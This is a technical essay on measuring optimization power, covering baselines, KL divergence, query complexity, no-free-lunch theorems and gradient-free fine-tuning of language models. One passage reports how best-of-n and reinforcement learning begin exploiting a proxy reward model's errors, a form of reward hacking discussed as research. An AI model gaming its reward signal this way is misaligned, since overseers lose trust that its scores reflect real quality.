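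Dividing the bits by the time taken still does not separate the algorithm from the speed of the hardware. Richard Kennaway considered this rate in a comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a post that reopened Yudkowsky's essay for discussion. He pointed out that the rate would rise in proportion to clock speed, and that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

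### Can a better baseline absorb difficulty?

Another defense keeps the formula and changes the baseline. It came up in the comments on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's earlier post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), where a reader imagined two buttons side by side. One brings about the best possible world by the agent's own standards, and the other delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores far more than pressing the second, although both seem equally hard. The reader also noted that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. If all possible states of the world count equally, a taco of the same rank earns the same score in both places.

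A baseline that fits the situation handles both examples. Someone who presses one of the two buttons at random gets the best world half the time, so choosing it scores 1 bit. Someone who wanders at random finds a taco less often in the desert than in Berkeley, so finding one in the desert scores more. The reader anticipated this reply and objected that finding the right baseline is "the entire problem", because knowing that tacos are less likely in the desert seems to require already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others.

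The objection goes too far in the taco example. As with the tidying robot, an experimenter could estimate the baseline without any theory of difficulty, by counting the tacos that random wanderers find in each place. But the same kind of experiment would not show the difference in difficulty between sorting the cards and opening the lock, because their accurate baselines are nearly equal. Random shuffling sorts 34 cards about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, and random dialing opens the lock about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸.

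To close the gap, the baseline would have to favor outcomes that take little computation to reach. Yudkowsky made a similar suggestion when he told Legg that an agent's search order is like a probability measure that gives most of its weight to the places the agent looks first, so solutions that seem obvious count as probable. If we gave the sorted order a probability of 1/141, where 141 is the number of comparisons, sorting the cards would score log₂(141), or 7.1 bits, and the lock could still score 128.

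However, no single baseline can do this for every goal. Merge sort can put the cards into any order the owner names, not only the numerical one, in at most 141 comparisons. The baseline would therefore have to give each of the 34! possible target orders a probability of at least 1/141. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 141 orders can have a probability that high, and nearly all the others must score far above 7.1 bits. We would have to choose a new baseline for each goal, which requires first working out how hard the goal is to reach.

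Legg made a related objection to a commenter named Andy, who had proposed transforming hard search spaces into easy ones so that their targets could be compared. One such transformation lists all the candidates from best to worst, which makes the optimum the first item. But whoever makes the list has already solved the problem, so finding the optimum no longer tests the optimizer. Yudkowsky granted part of this too, remarking that anyone who substitutes a different measure brings their own intelligence into the problem.

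### KL divergence across training methods

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) met a similar difficulty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which compares two ways of improving a language model's answers. Both use a *reward model*, a network that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* changes the language model itself, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Both methods then optimized a proxy's score.

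Gao and colleagues recorded how far each method had moved the answers from the original model's, using the KL divergence. For best-of-n they used the formula

$$D_{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

KL divergence is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Taking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 gives 10. Optimization power is close to this. If no two answers tie, the best of n has an average optimization power of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats relative to the original model, which is always between 1 and 1.6 nats more than the KL divergence.

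Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar gains. The gold score also followed a different curve for each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, with constants α and β fitted to each case. Both curves rise and then fall as the methods begin to exploit the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Changes to the answers that are unrelated to the reward add to the divergence without improving the score, while a small change that affects the reward directly can improve it a lot. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold score.

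The usual KL figure counts all of the disturbance, including irrelevant changes. Garrabrant's measure would exclude those changes because it counts only the smallest disturbance that gives an equally good result.

The experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, but later papers have continued to measure optimization by KL divergence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used it as the "degree of optimization" for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted them too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the best-of-n formula as an upper bound. It also cites evidence that best-of-n often achieves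 a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which agrees with the 2022 comparison.

A theorem in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, helps to explain why the yardstick is useful and why it misleads. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A method with a KL budget of K nats, trained on M comparisons between answers, can then raise the average reward by at most

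$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds for every method, but a method may fall well short of it. Best-of-1,000 comes close if it can see the true rewards: it gains 3.24σ on average, against a ceiling of 3.44σ. A method that spends the same 5.9 nats on irrelevant changes gains nothing. KL divergence therefore limits the possible gain without measuring the actual one.

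The term in M also determines how much information a given gain requires. When comparisons are the bottleneck, doubling the maximum gain requires raising their number to roughly the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues found that a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the model's answers.

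The bound does not include computation. Best-of-1,000 has to generate a thousand answers to every question. A model trained by reinforcement learning can generate just one, but training it takes computation beforehand.

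## Cost in queries: searching a black box

Optimization power is the logarithm of the number of queries that blind search needs. Other methods can need far fewer queries. The number depends on what each query returns and what the agent already knows about the problem.

### What a query returns

Suppose an agent has to find a hidden point a in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Each coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and 20 binary digits per coordinate are precise enough. The agent knows that a candidate's score is its squared distance from a, but it doesn't know a. The number of queries depends on the kind of answer:

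- *Yes or no.* The agent learns only whether the candidate is the hidden point. It can do no better than guess, and needs about 2^19,999 queries on average.
- *A comparison.* The agent learns which of two candidates is closer. To be sure of success it needs at least 20,000 comparisons, one for each binary digit.
- *A number.* The agent learns the score itself, and 1,001 queries are enough to locate a. It queries the origin, and then the point one unit along each axis. The score at the point on axis i minus the score at the origin is 1 − 2aᵢ, which gives the coordinate aᵢ.
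- *A gradient.* The gradient at x is 2(x − a), so one query gives all 1,000 coordinates, although a gradient may take more work to compute than a score.

An agent can need far fewer queries when it sees the score of each try than when it sees only how its tries rank. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, study a problem that, slightly adapted, is like a lock with n switches. Each correctly set switch adds a different power of two to the score. The agent can therefore tell which switches are right by writing a single score in binary, so it needs at most two queries. If it sees only the ranking, the number of queries it needs grows at least in proportion to n/log n.

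### Charging for queries and computation

*Information-based complexity*, a field that Traub developed with Henryk Woźniakowski and others, studies problems where an agent can learn about the objective only through a finite number of queries. Woźniakowski, in *Overview of Information-Based Complexity*, writes the cost of a solution as

$$\text{cost} = c\,n + k$$

Here n is the number of queries, and c is the number of computing steps that one query counts as. The last term, k, is the number of computing steps the agent takes to choose its queries and turn the answers into a solution. Usually c is much larger than 1, and for many problems theorists find precise bounds by studying the queries alone.

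Woźniakowski's example is a continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, so it crosses zero somewhere in between. Suppose the interval has length 1 and the agent must locate a crossing to within one millionth. If the agent has to choose all its query points in advance, it needs 499,999, evenly spaced. If it can wait for each answer before choosing the next point, 19 are enough, and no method can guarantee the same precision with fewer. The agent queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the sign changes, and repeats.

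This method, called bisection, uses only the sign of each value, so for the worst function in the class, knowing the full value helps no more than knowing its sign. On typical smooth functions, the sizes of the values help. A method that uses them needs, on average, a number of queries proportional to log₂ log₂(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, whereas bisection needs about log₂(1/ε).

The method with the fewest queries isn't always the fastest. The 499,999 evenly spaced queries don't depend on one another, so an agent with enough processors can make them all in the time of one query. Bisection takes the time of 19, because each query depends on the answer to the one before.

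### The cost of blind search

Suppose the outcome set has a baseline probability of p = 2^−k, which makes it a target of k bits. Blind search hits it with probability p on every draw. Let D be the average number of draws until the first hit. The agent always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started:

$$D = 1 + (1-p)\,D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D = \frac{1}{p} = 2^k$$

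A target of 20 bits takes 1,048,576 draws on average, and each further bit doubles that number. Individual runs vary widely. For a target of k bits, the agent has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 2^k draws, and it needs about 4.6 times as many for a 99% chance.

Remembering failed tries saves little unless the outcome set contains very few candidates. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives an average of (N + 1)/(m + 1) queries for a search that never repeats a candidate, where N is the number of candidates and m is the number that are good enough. For the six-digit lock with one correct code, remembering failed tries halves the average number of tries. If a thousand codes open the lock, it reduces the average only from 1,000 tries to 999.

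An agent may instead have a fixed budget of n draws and keep the best one, as in best-of-n sampling. Its expected optimization power in bits is

$$\mathrm{E}[OP] = \frac{H_n}{\ln 2}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n$$

The derivation has four steps:

1. For each draw, let U be the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good. If there are no ties, U is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
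2. The draw's score in nats is −ln U. This has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average.
3. The best draw has the highest score, so its score corresponds to the time until the last of n such events has happened. The first of them takes 1/n of a minute on average, the next another 1/(n − 1), and the last one a full minute. These times add up to H_n.
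4. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats into bits.

The best of a thousand draws therefore scores 10.8 bits on average, and the best of a million scores 20.8. These averages are slightly higher than log₂ n because a few lucky runs score many extra bits. Under blind search, making a thousand times as many draws adds only ten bits.

### The least number of comparisons

Suppose the search space consists of 2^k groups of equal probability. One group is the target, but the agent doesn't know which. It can ask questions with two possible answers, such as which of two candidates is better. After q questions there are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers. A deterministic method returns one candidate for each sequence, so it can return at most 2^q different candidates. To succeed whichever group is the target, it must be able to return a candidate from every group. This requires 2^q ≥ 2^k, so q must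 be at least k.

An agent can succeed with fewer answers if it is lucky. If the target is chosen at random, the agent's chance of success after q answers is at most 2^(q−k), so each answer can at most double it.

An agent reaches the bound if every question halves the remaining possibilities. If the six-digit lock showed whether the code was higher or lower than each number dialed, an agent could open it within 20 tries.

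Answers with more possible values lower the bound. Suppose each query has at most b possible answers and any of N candidates might be the only best one. Droste and colleagues prove that the best method then needs at least ⌈log_b N⌉ − 1 queries on average, where the brackets mean rounding up. Consider the 34 cards again, with a judge who counts how many pairs are in the wrong order. The count runs from 0 to 561, which gives 562 possible answers and a lower bound of 13 queries. A method in the same paper needs at most 35:

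1. The agent lays out the cards in any order and asks for the count. It then moves the front card to the back and asks again, until each card has been at the front.
2. Moving a card changes only the pairs that include it. If the card has rank r, the r − 1 lower cards were on the wrong side of it before the move, and the 34 − r higher cards are on the wrong side afterwards.
3. The count therefore falls by 2r − 35. A fall of 15, for example, means that the card has rank 25.
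4. After 34 layouts the agent knows every rank, and its 35th layout is the sorted order.

Merge sort takes up to 141 comparisons to do the same job.

### One observed bit, many bits of optimization

An agent can produce more bits of optimization than it has observed, despite what the comparison bound might suggest. On the string of ten million alternating bits, an agent that knows the rule scores 9,999,999 bits without making any queries. Wentworth asked whether one extra bit of observation can ever add more than one bit of optimization. In his question, the amount of optimization is how much someone could learn about the agent's goal by looking at the outcome.

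Observing one bit can add more than one bit of optimization, and the gain has no upper limit. For example, a gate might accept a 1,000-bit number and let it through only if its last bit matches a hidden coin toss, and otherwise output zero. An agent that can't see the coin loses half its messages, so it gets about 500 bits through per attempt on average. An agent that sees the coin sets the last bit to match and uses the other 999 freely, so the one observed bit adds 499 bits of optimization. A longer number would make the gain larger. In another example, a 50-bit password protects a channel that carries a million bits. An agent that guesses the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, and an agent that knows it gets the full million through.

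This is consistent with the comparison bound, which concerns only what the agent doesn't yet know. The agent at the gate knows which message it wants to send and lacks only the result of the coin toss. The agent at the channel lacks 50 bits, so it needs at least 50 yes-or-no answers to be sure of the password. Wentworth also gives an informal argument for a limit. An agent that can't see the coin can always guess and will be right half the time, so seeing it should do little more than double what the agent achieves. Fifty such doublings turn a billionth of a bit into a million bits.

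The dull person who learned the password to a huge bank account is a similar case. So little information can have such a large effect only because other people built the bank and filled the account.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible objectives. In symbols, for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

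$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here d_m is the sequence of scores that a method receives from its first m distinct queries. The sum runs over every function f from a finite set of candidates to a finite set of scores. Each sequence of scores occurs as often for one method as for the other, so any performance measure based on the scores has the same average for both. Even when the goal is to find the highest point, a method that always moves downhill does as well on average as one that moves uphill.

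The result follows from averaging over all functions with equal weight, which is the same as rolling a fair die for each candidate's score. The scores already seen then carry no information about the others, so it doesn't matter which candidate the agent tries next. The theorem covers only the number of different queries, and Wolpert and Macready exclude running time.

Real objectives rarely assign scores at random. According to a later version of the theorem, which Igel and Toussaint discuss, all methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely objectives only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling the scores of any objective in the set among the candidates always produces an objective that is also in the set. Such sets are rare. With four candidates and two possible scores, there are 16 objectives and 65,535 non-empty sets of them, of which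 only 31 are closed under permutation.

Most structured problems fail this condition. One example is the set of all maps on which the altitude never changes by more than ten meters between neighboring squares. Shuffling the altitudes of a mountainous map would put peaks next to valleys, so the shuffled map wouldn't belong to the set. Igel and Toussaint prove that limiting steepness or the number of local minima generally breaks the condition. They add that this only makes an advantage possible, a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. Wolpert and Macready similarly insist that structure is a reason to prefer a method only if someone knows the structure and builds it into the method.

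Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested the smallest interesting case, with four candidates and two possible scores, and compared all 24 orders in which a search can visit the candidates. Results on all 16 objectives were consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, but on new sets made by adding and subtracting these objectives, some orders did consistently better than others. The orders were fixed in advance, so the experiment shows the effect of choosing a set of objectives rather than the benefit of learning from scores.

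An objective with a short description can still be hard to search. A program that describes the lock needs only a few fixed instructions and the code, which takes about 20 bits, yet no objective with a million candidates is harder to search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) weights each objective by 2^−K, much as the Legg-Hutter measure weights environments. Some methods then do better than others, but because of objectives like the lock, the average number of queries that any method needs to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, because the constant of proportionality may be as small as 2^−100.

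These theorems also apply to David's suggestion of scoring an optimizer by its average performance over a class of landscapes. If the class contains every landscape, all optimizers that never repeat a query get the same score for the same number of queries. When the class is limited to structured landscapes, the ranking depends on which structures the examiner includes.

### Few queries, much computation

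A count of queries can greatly understate the work a task takes. In a network, a *clique* is a group of nodes that are all directly linked to one another. Finding the largest clique is *NP-hard*, so unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Droste and colleagues turn this into a black-box problem by hiding the network. The agent may query any group of nodes, and the score is the group's size if it is a clique and 0 if it isn't.

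For a network of 100 nodes, the agent can proceed as follows:

1. It queries every pair of nodes. There are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, and each scores 2 if the nodes have a link and 0 if they don't.
2. It now has a complete map of the network, so it can work out the largest clique without any further queries.
3. It submits that clique as query number 4,951.

A network of 100 nodes has 2¹⁰⁰ groups of nodes, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so blind search could be hopeless. The 4,950 queries in effect turn black-box access into white-box access, but the computation that follows is hard. Checking every group at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Good algorithms skip nearly all of the groups and can handle 100 nodes. The worst-case work of every known algorithm still grows exponentially with the number of nodes, while the number of queries grows only as its square. Doerr discusses other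 NP-hard problems that need similarly few queries.

A problem that is easy with full information can also become hard as a black box. Given a table of distances between ten towns, a computer can find the shortest routes from one town to all the others almost instantly. In a black-box version, Droste and colleagues let the agent propose only a complete tree of roads and learn its total cost. If only one tree consists of open roads and all others have infinite cost, finding it is the same problem as opening the lock. There are 100 million trees that connect ten towns, so even the best method needs about 50 million queries on average. If the agent instead learns the length of the route to each town separately, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of towns.

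Droste and colleagues conclude that a model that doesn't count computation is too permissive. They suggest limiting the time an agent may spend choosing a query, or the number of past candidates it may remember. If the agent must finish in polynomial time, the clique problem is no longer easy, unless P = NP. In *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, Lehre and Witt (2010) say that the original model's bounds for standard test problems are lower than popular search methods typically achieve, and they study a more restricted model.

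### Agents that act only once

Some agents can't test their options before choosing one. If an alarm goes off after the first wrong code, a burglar who guesses and a locksmith who has the maker's record of the code each get one try. The burglar succeeds one time in a million and the locksmith every time, but both make one query, so the query count doesn't distinguish them.

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimization. In *selection*, such as simulated annealing, a system can try any candidate, see how good it is and try again, and only the final choice matters. In *control*, a system follows a single path, and every step affects what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile, for example, gets sensor readings on the way but flies only once. Another essay, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its user to any point in space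 and back, so the user could search for the target one place at a time.

Demski connects selection and control through the cost of a query. If queries cost almost nothing, a system can check every candidate and needs no skill. As the cost rises, it has to choose its queries more carefully. At infinite cost, it must produce a single candidate without testing any, and selection becomes pure control. Demski doesn't think this fully captures the distinction, since a thermostat with perfect temperature readings is still a controller, and many search algorithms work with imperfect scores.

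Counting real trials does not measure the resources used by an agent that acts only once, because the count is always one. A chess program, for example, may examine millions of moves in its internal model before it makes one in the real game. These examinations are queries to the model, and they use computation. Their results are only as good as the model, so Demski separates how well an agent chooses within its model from how well it does in the real world. A controller may do no search of its own, because a designer or natural selection has already done it.

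Sometimes the results of trials count toward the outcome. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each pull gives information about a machine, and the agent keeps the payout, so it has to balance trying uncertain machines against staying with the best one so far. Demski counts this as control because every choice matters. Testing bad machines already lowers the total winnings, so a measure that also subtracted those losses would count them twice.

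## Random, evolutionary and gradient search compared

A single problem makes it easier to compare search methods. Imagine a bowl in 100 dimensions, where each point x is a candidate and its score is the height of the bowl at that point:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \lambda_i\,(x_i - a_i)^2$$

The agent searches for the lowest score without knowing the lowest point, a. The number λᵢ is the curvature in direction i. If all the curvatures are equal, the bowl is round. The *condition number*, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, measures how far the bowl is from round.

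The baseline distribution is uniform over the region inside the rim. The target surrounds the lowest point and has the same shape as the rim, but is a tenth as wide in every direction. In 100 dimensions, its share of the volume is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Any agent that reaches it scores at least 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits.

### Five ways down the bowl

*Blind search* draws points at random inside the rim and keeps the lowest. It needs 10¹⁰⁰ queries on average. A billion computers each making a billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have made only about 4 × 10³⁵.

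*Mutation with selection* starts from a point on the rim and improves it. The simplest version is the (1+1) evolution strategy, named for its one parent and one offspring:

1. Add a small random number to every coordinate of the current point.
2. Query the new point. Keep it if it is lower, and otherwise go back to the old one.
3. If more than one in five recent mutations succeeded, make the mutations larger. If fewer did, make them smaller.

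To estimate the number of queries, let R be the distance to the lowest point of a round bowl in d dimensions, and let each mutation add normally distributed noise with standard deviation sR/d to every coordinate. The mutation moves the point toward the center by (sR/d)z, where z is a standard normal number and may be negative. It also moves the point sideways, which adds about s²R/2d to the distance. It therefore succeeds if z is greater than s/2. Counting failures as zero, the average progress is greatest at s = 1.22, where 27% of mutations succeed and the logarithm of the distance falls by about 0.202/d per query. The number of queries needed to shrink the distance tenfold is then

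$$\frac{\ln 10}{0.202/100} \approx 1{,}140$$

The one-fifth rule makes the mutations slightly too large and brings the figure to about 1,200. *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (2018) proves that on a round bowl the expected number of queries grows in proportion to d and to the logarithm of the required precision. Its lower bound for this example is 57. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) proves that progress continues at a steady rate on a wider class of functions. The method only compares scores, so any change of scale that preserves their order does not affect it.

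*Gradient descent* moves against the gradient, which points uphill:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\nabla f(x)$$

Here η sets the step length. On a round bowl, a step of the right length lands on the lowest point. Suppose instead that the curvatures range from 1 to 10, so the condition number is 10. With η = 2/11, each step multiplies the distance in direction i by 1 − 2λᵢ/11, which lies between −9/11 and 9/11. After 12 steps, at most (9/11)¹², or 9%, of the original distance remains in any direction, and the agent is inside the target.

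An agent that can query only scores can estimate the gradient by *finite differences*. It queries the current point, takes a tiny step along each axis in turn, and divides each change in score by the length of the step. This takes 101 queries per gradient, so 12 gradient steps take 1,212.

*Newton's method* also uses the second derivatives, arranged in a table H:

$$x \leftarrow x - H^{-1}\nabla f(x)$$

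For the bowl, the gradient is H(x − a), so multiplying it by the inverse of H gives x − a. Subtracting this from x reaches the lowest point in one step, whatever the condition number. But that step requires computing 5,050 different second derivatives and solving 100 equations in 100 unknowns, which takes about 333,000 multiplications by ordinary elimination. With a billion parameters there would be about 5 × 10¹⁷ second derivatives, far too many to store.

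| Method | What a query returns | Queries | Bits per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | a score | 10¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁹⁸ |
| (1+1) evolution strategy, round bowl | a comparison | about 1,100 | 0.29 |
| Gradient descent with finite differences, condition number 10 | a score | about 1,200 | 0.27 |
| Gradient descent with exact gradients, condition number 10 | a gradient | 12 | 28 |
| Newton's method | a gradient and second derivatives | 1 | 332 |

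By far the largest reduction in queries comes from starting each one from the last success. The evolution strategy needs about 10⁹⁷ times fewer queries than blind search, even though each query shows only whether a mutation made things better or worse. At one bit per comparison, the minimum is 332 queries, and the evolution strategy comes fairly close, using about three and a half times that number.

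### Random candidates and noisy gradients

"Stochastic" has two senses in this field. An evolution strategy is stochastic because it chooses its candidates at random, even if every score is exact. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) is stochastic because its gradients are noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD as following noisy gradients with a decreasing step size.

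The score of a neural network is usually its average error over many training examples. SGD's gradient is noisy because, to save work, SGD computes it on a small random batch of those examples. With 10,000 examples and batches of 32, a step takes about 1/313 of the work of a full gradient. The batch gradients average out to the exact gradient, so their errors tend to cancel over many steps. SGD therefore has little in common with a random walk, although both involve chance.

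### Why exact gradients are cheap

Finite differences need one more function value than there are variables, so a single gradient for a model with a billion parameters would take a billion and one evaluations. *Reverse-mode differentiation*, which machine learning researchers call backpropagation when they apply it to neural networks, gets the whole gradient for the price of a few. Take f = (xy + z)² at x = 2, y = 3, z = 1:

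1. Compute the function and store the intermediate results: a = xy = 6, b = a + z = 7, f = b² = 49.
2. Work backward from the end. A small change in b changes f by 2b = 14 times as much.
3. Since b is a + z, a change in a or in z also has 14 times the effect on f.
4. Since a is xy, a change in x has 14 × 3 = 42 times the effect, and a change in y has 14 × 2 = 28 times the effect.

The gradient is (42, 28, 14). Each operation in the forward calculation adds only a few operations to the backward one, however many variables there are. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that computing a function and all its partial derivatives together takes at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as computing the function alone. Andreas Griewank later bounded the total work at five times that of the function alone. Under that bound, the 12 steps of gradient descent take no more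 work than 60 function evaluations, compared with 1,212 using finite differences. For a billion parameters, the backward calculation reduces the work per gradient by a factor of about 200 million.

Computing gradients this way requires white-box access. Someone who can only submit x, y and z and read off the answer 49 has no intermediate results to work back through. An engineer who tests wing shapes in a wind tunnel is in the same position, because there is no program to differentiate. Gradients therefore take little compute only for agents that have the program, and a comparison between such an agent and one with black-box access partly reflects a difference in what they know.

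### The dimension penalty

Without the program, an agent can still estimate a gradient from two function values:

$$\hat g = \frac{f(x+uz)-f(x)}{u}\,z$$

Here z is a random direction and u is a tiny number. The fraction is the slope along z, and multiplying it by z turns it into a step. If the components of z are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1, the estimate is correct on average, apart from a small error that vanishes as u approaches 0. But a single estimate is very noisy. If z always has length √d, the average squared length of the estimate is d times that of the true gradient, so the agent must take smaller steps, and more of them.

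For convex functions, which have no low points other than the lowest, Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny showed that methods of this type usually need at most about d times as many iterations as gradient methods. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013), Duchi, Jordan and colleagues considered convex problems with noisy scores. The error after k iterations is proportional to √(d/k) with pairs of function values and to √(1/k) with gradients, so reaching the same precision without gradients takes about d times as many iterations. They also proved that no other method based on pairs of function values does much better in the worst case, which means that for these problems the factor of d comes from black-box access.

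A 100-fold increase in steps is bearable, but a language model has billions of parameters, so a thousand-step training run would take trillions of steps.

### Language models fine-tuned without gradients

The penalty can be much smaller in practice. Developers first *pretrain* a language model on a large amount of text and then *fine-tune* it for particular tasks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes MeZO, a method that fine-tunes with a two-value estimate like the one above. MeZO performed comparably to backpropagation on many tasks, although classical theory suggested it would be catastrophically slow. It also used up to 12 times less memory, because it has no intermediate results to store. According to *OAT-Rephrase* (2025), the difference from full fine-tuning was less than 1% on 7 of 11 tasks. A later variant, *AdaMeZO*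 (2026), improved average accuracy by another 1.2% to 1.7%.

Malladi and colleagues credited pretraining and suitable prompts. Their explanation is consistent with an earlier paper, *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), which showed that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can be as effective as adjusting all of them. If so, the number of dimensions that affect the penalty may be much smaller than the parameter count.

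Evolution strategies carried the idea further. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion of them. In each round, the method does the following:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add random noise to every parameter of each copy.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation.
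4. Multiply each copy's noise by its adjusted score, average the results, and move the original model a small step in that direction.

Qiu and colleagues tested seven models on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They gave every method the same number of evaluations. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. It usually matched them with less than 20% of the evaluations, even though the researchers tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model and used one fixed setting for their own method.

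This result does not show an advantage over exact gradients. Answers in Countdown are scored as right or wrong, so the reward has no useful slope. Reinforcement learning can differentiate the model but not the reward, so it also relies on noisy gradient estimates from randomly sampled answers.

A population of 30 was surprising because earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller models. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. After a certain point in training, nearly every perturbed copy scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. A (1+1) evolution strategy with mutations of that size would have rejected almost all of the copies and made almost no progress.

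Their explanation is that random perturbations in so many dimensions have almost exactly the same length, so the curvature of the landscape lowers all the scores by similar amounts. The remaining differences show which directions are better. With smaller perturbations, some copies did beat the original, but training was slower because small irregularities in the score masked the differences. Stepping toward the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging over all of them.

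Dailey and colleagues approximate the average gain per round as

$$\frac{\alpha\,\|g\|^2}{\sqrt{\|g\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)+\frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{\sigma^2}}}\;-\;\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

The first term is the progress along the gradient g, and the second is the damage done by random sideways movement. N is the population size, α the step size, σ the size of the perturbations and σ_ξ the size of the irregularities in the score. Q is the matrix of curvatures, and tr(Q) is their sum over all directions. The model moves about √(7 × 10⁹/30), or 15,000, units sideways for every unit it moves along the gradient.

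The number of dimensions, d, affects the formula only through tr(Q). A flat direction adds nothing to tr(Q), so movement along it does no harm. In a round bowl every direction curves, so tr(Q) grows in proportion to d and the dimension penalty returns. Fine-tuning avoids most of the penalty if the landscape around a pretrained model is nearly flat in most directions, which would fit the experiments. A larger population reduces only the second term, and in the Sudoku experiments the gain stopped rising at a population of about 30.

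Some researchers are less confident about plain evolution strategies. *Hyper-ES* (2026) points out that a random direction in a billion dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the most useful one. The model can therefore drift a long way with little progress, and training can become unstable. The paper proposes searching only a small space built from descent directions.

Training from scratch takes much more compute without gradients. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which makes huge populations practical by building each perturbation from two thin matrices. They used it to pretrain a small language model with whole-number weights. With a population of 1,048,576, the model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size.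 But the EGGROLL run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and a population of two did much worse. The two models also had different designs, so the better score isn't due to the training method alone.

The thin matrices themselves reduce accuracy only slightly. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, for matrices 4,096 wide, the thin matrices add only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate. Their own version, which needs one evaluation per direction instead of two, did better in 11 of 14 fine-tuning comparisons at equal running time.

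Random search can find better versions of a pretrained model among those with similar weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 versions of a model by randomly changing its weights, kept the 50 best and combined their answers by vote. This matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies in most tests when each method used the same amount of computation for training. However, part of the gain came from better formatting, and each answer took 50 times as much computation. Good versions of small or untrained models were too rare for random search to find. The successful versions score few bits of optimization when the baseline is randomly changed pretrained weights. They would score far more against fully random weights, but most of those bits came from pretraining by gradient descent.

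### Where gradients fail

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, and on a *plateau* it is zero. Scores that count right and wrong answers consist of plateaus with sudden jumps between them. Evolution strategies can handle some plateaus because they use the average score of many randomly perturbed copies. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold one standard deviation of the perturbations away from the original. About 16% of the copies land beyond it, and the average rises as the original moves closer, so the search has a slope to follow. This doesn't help with the combination lock, where the copies almost never land on the right code.

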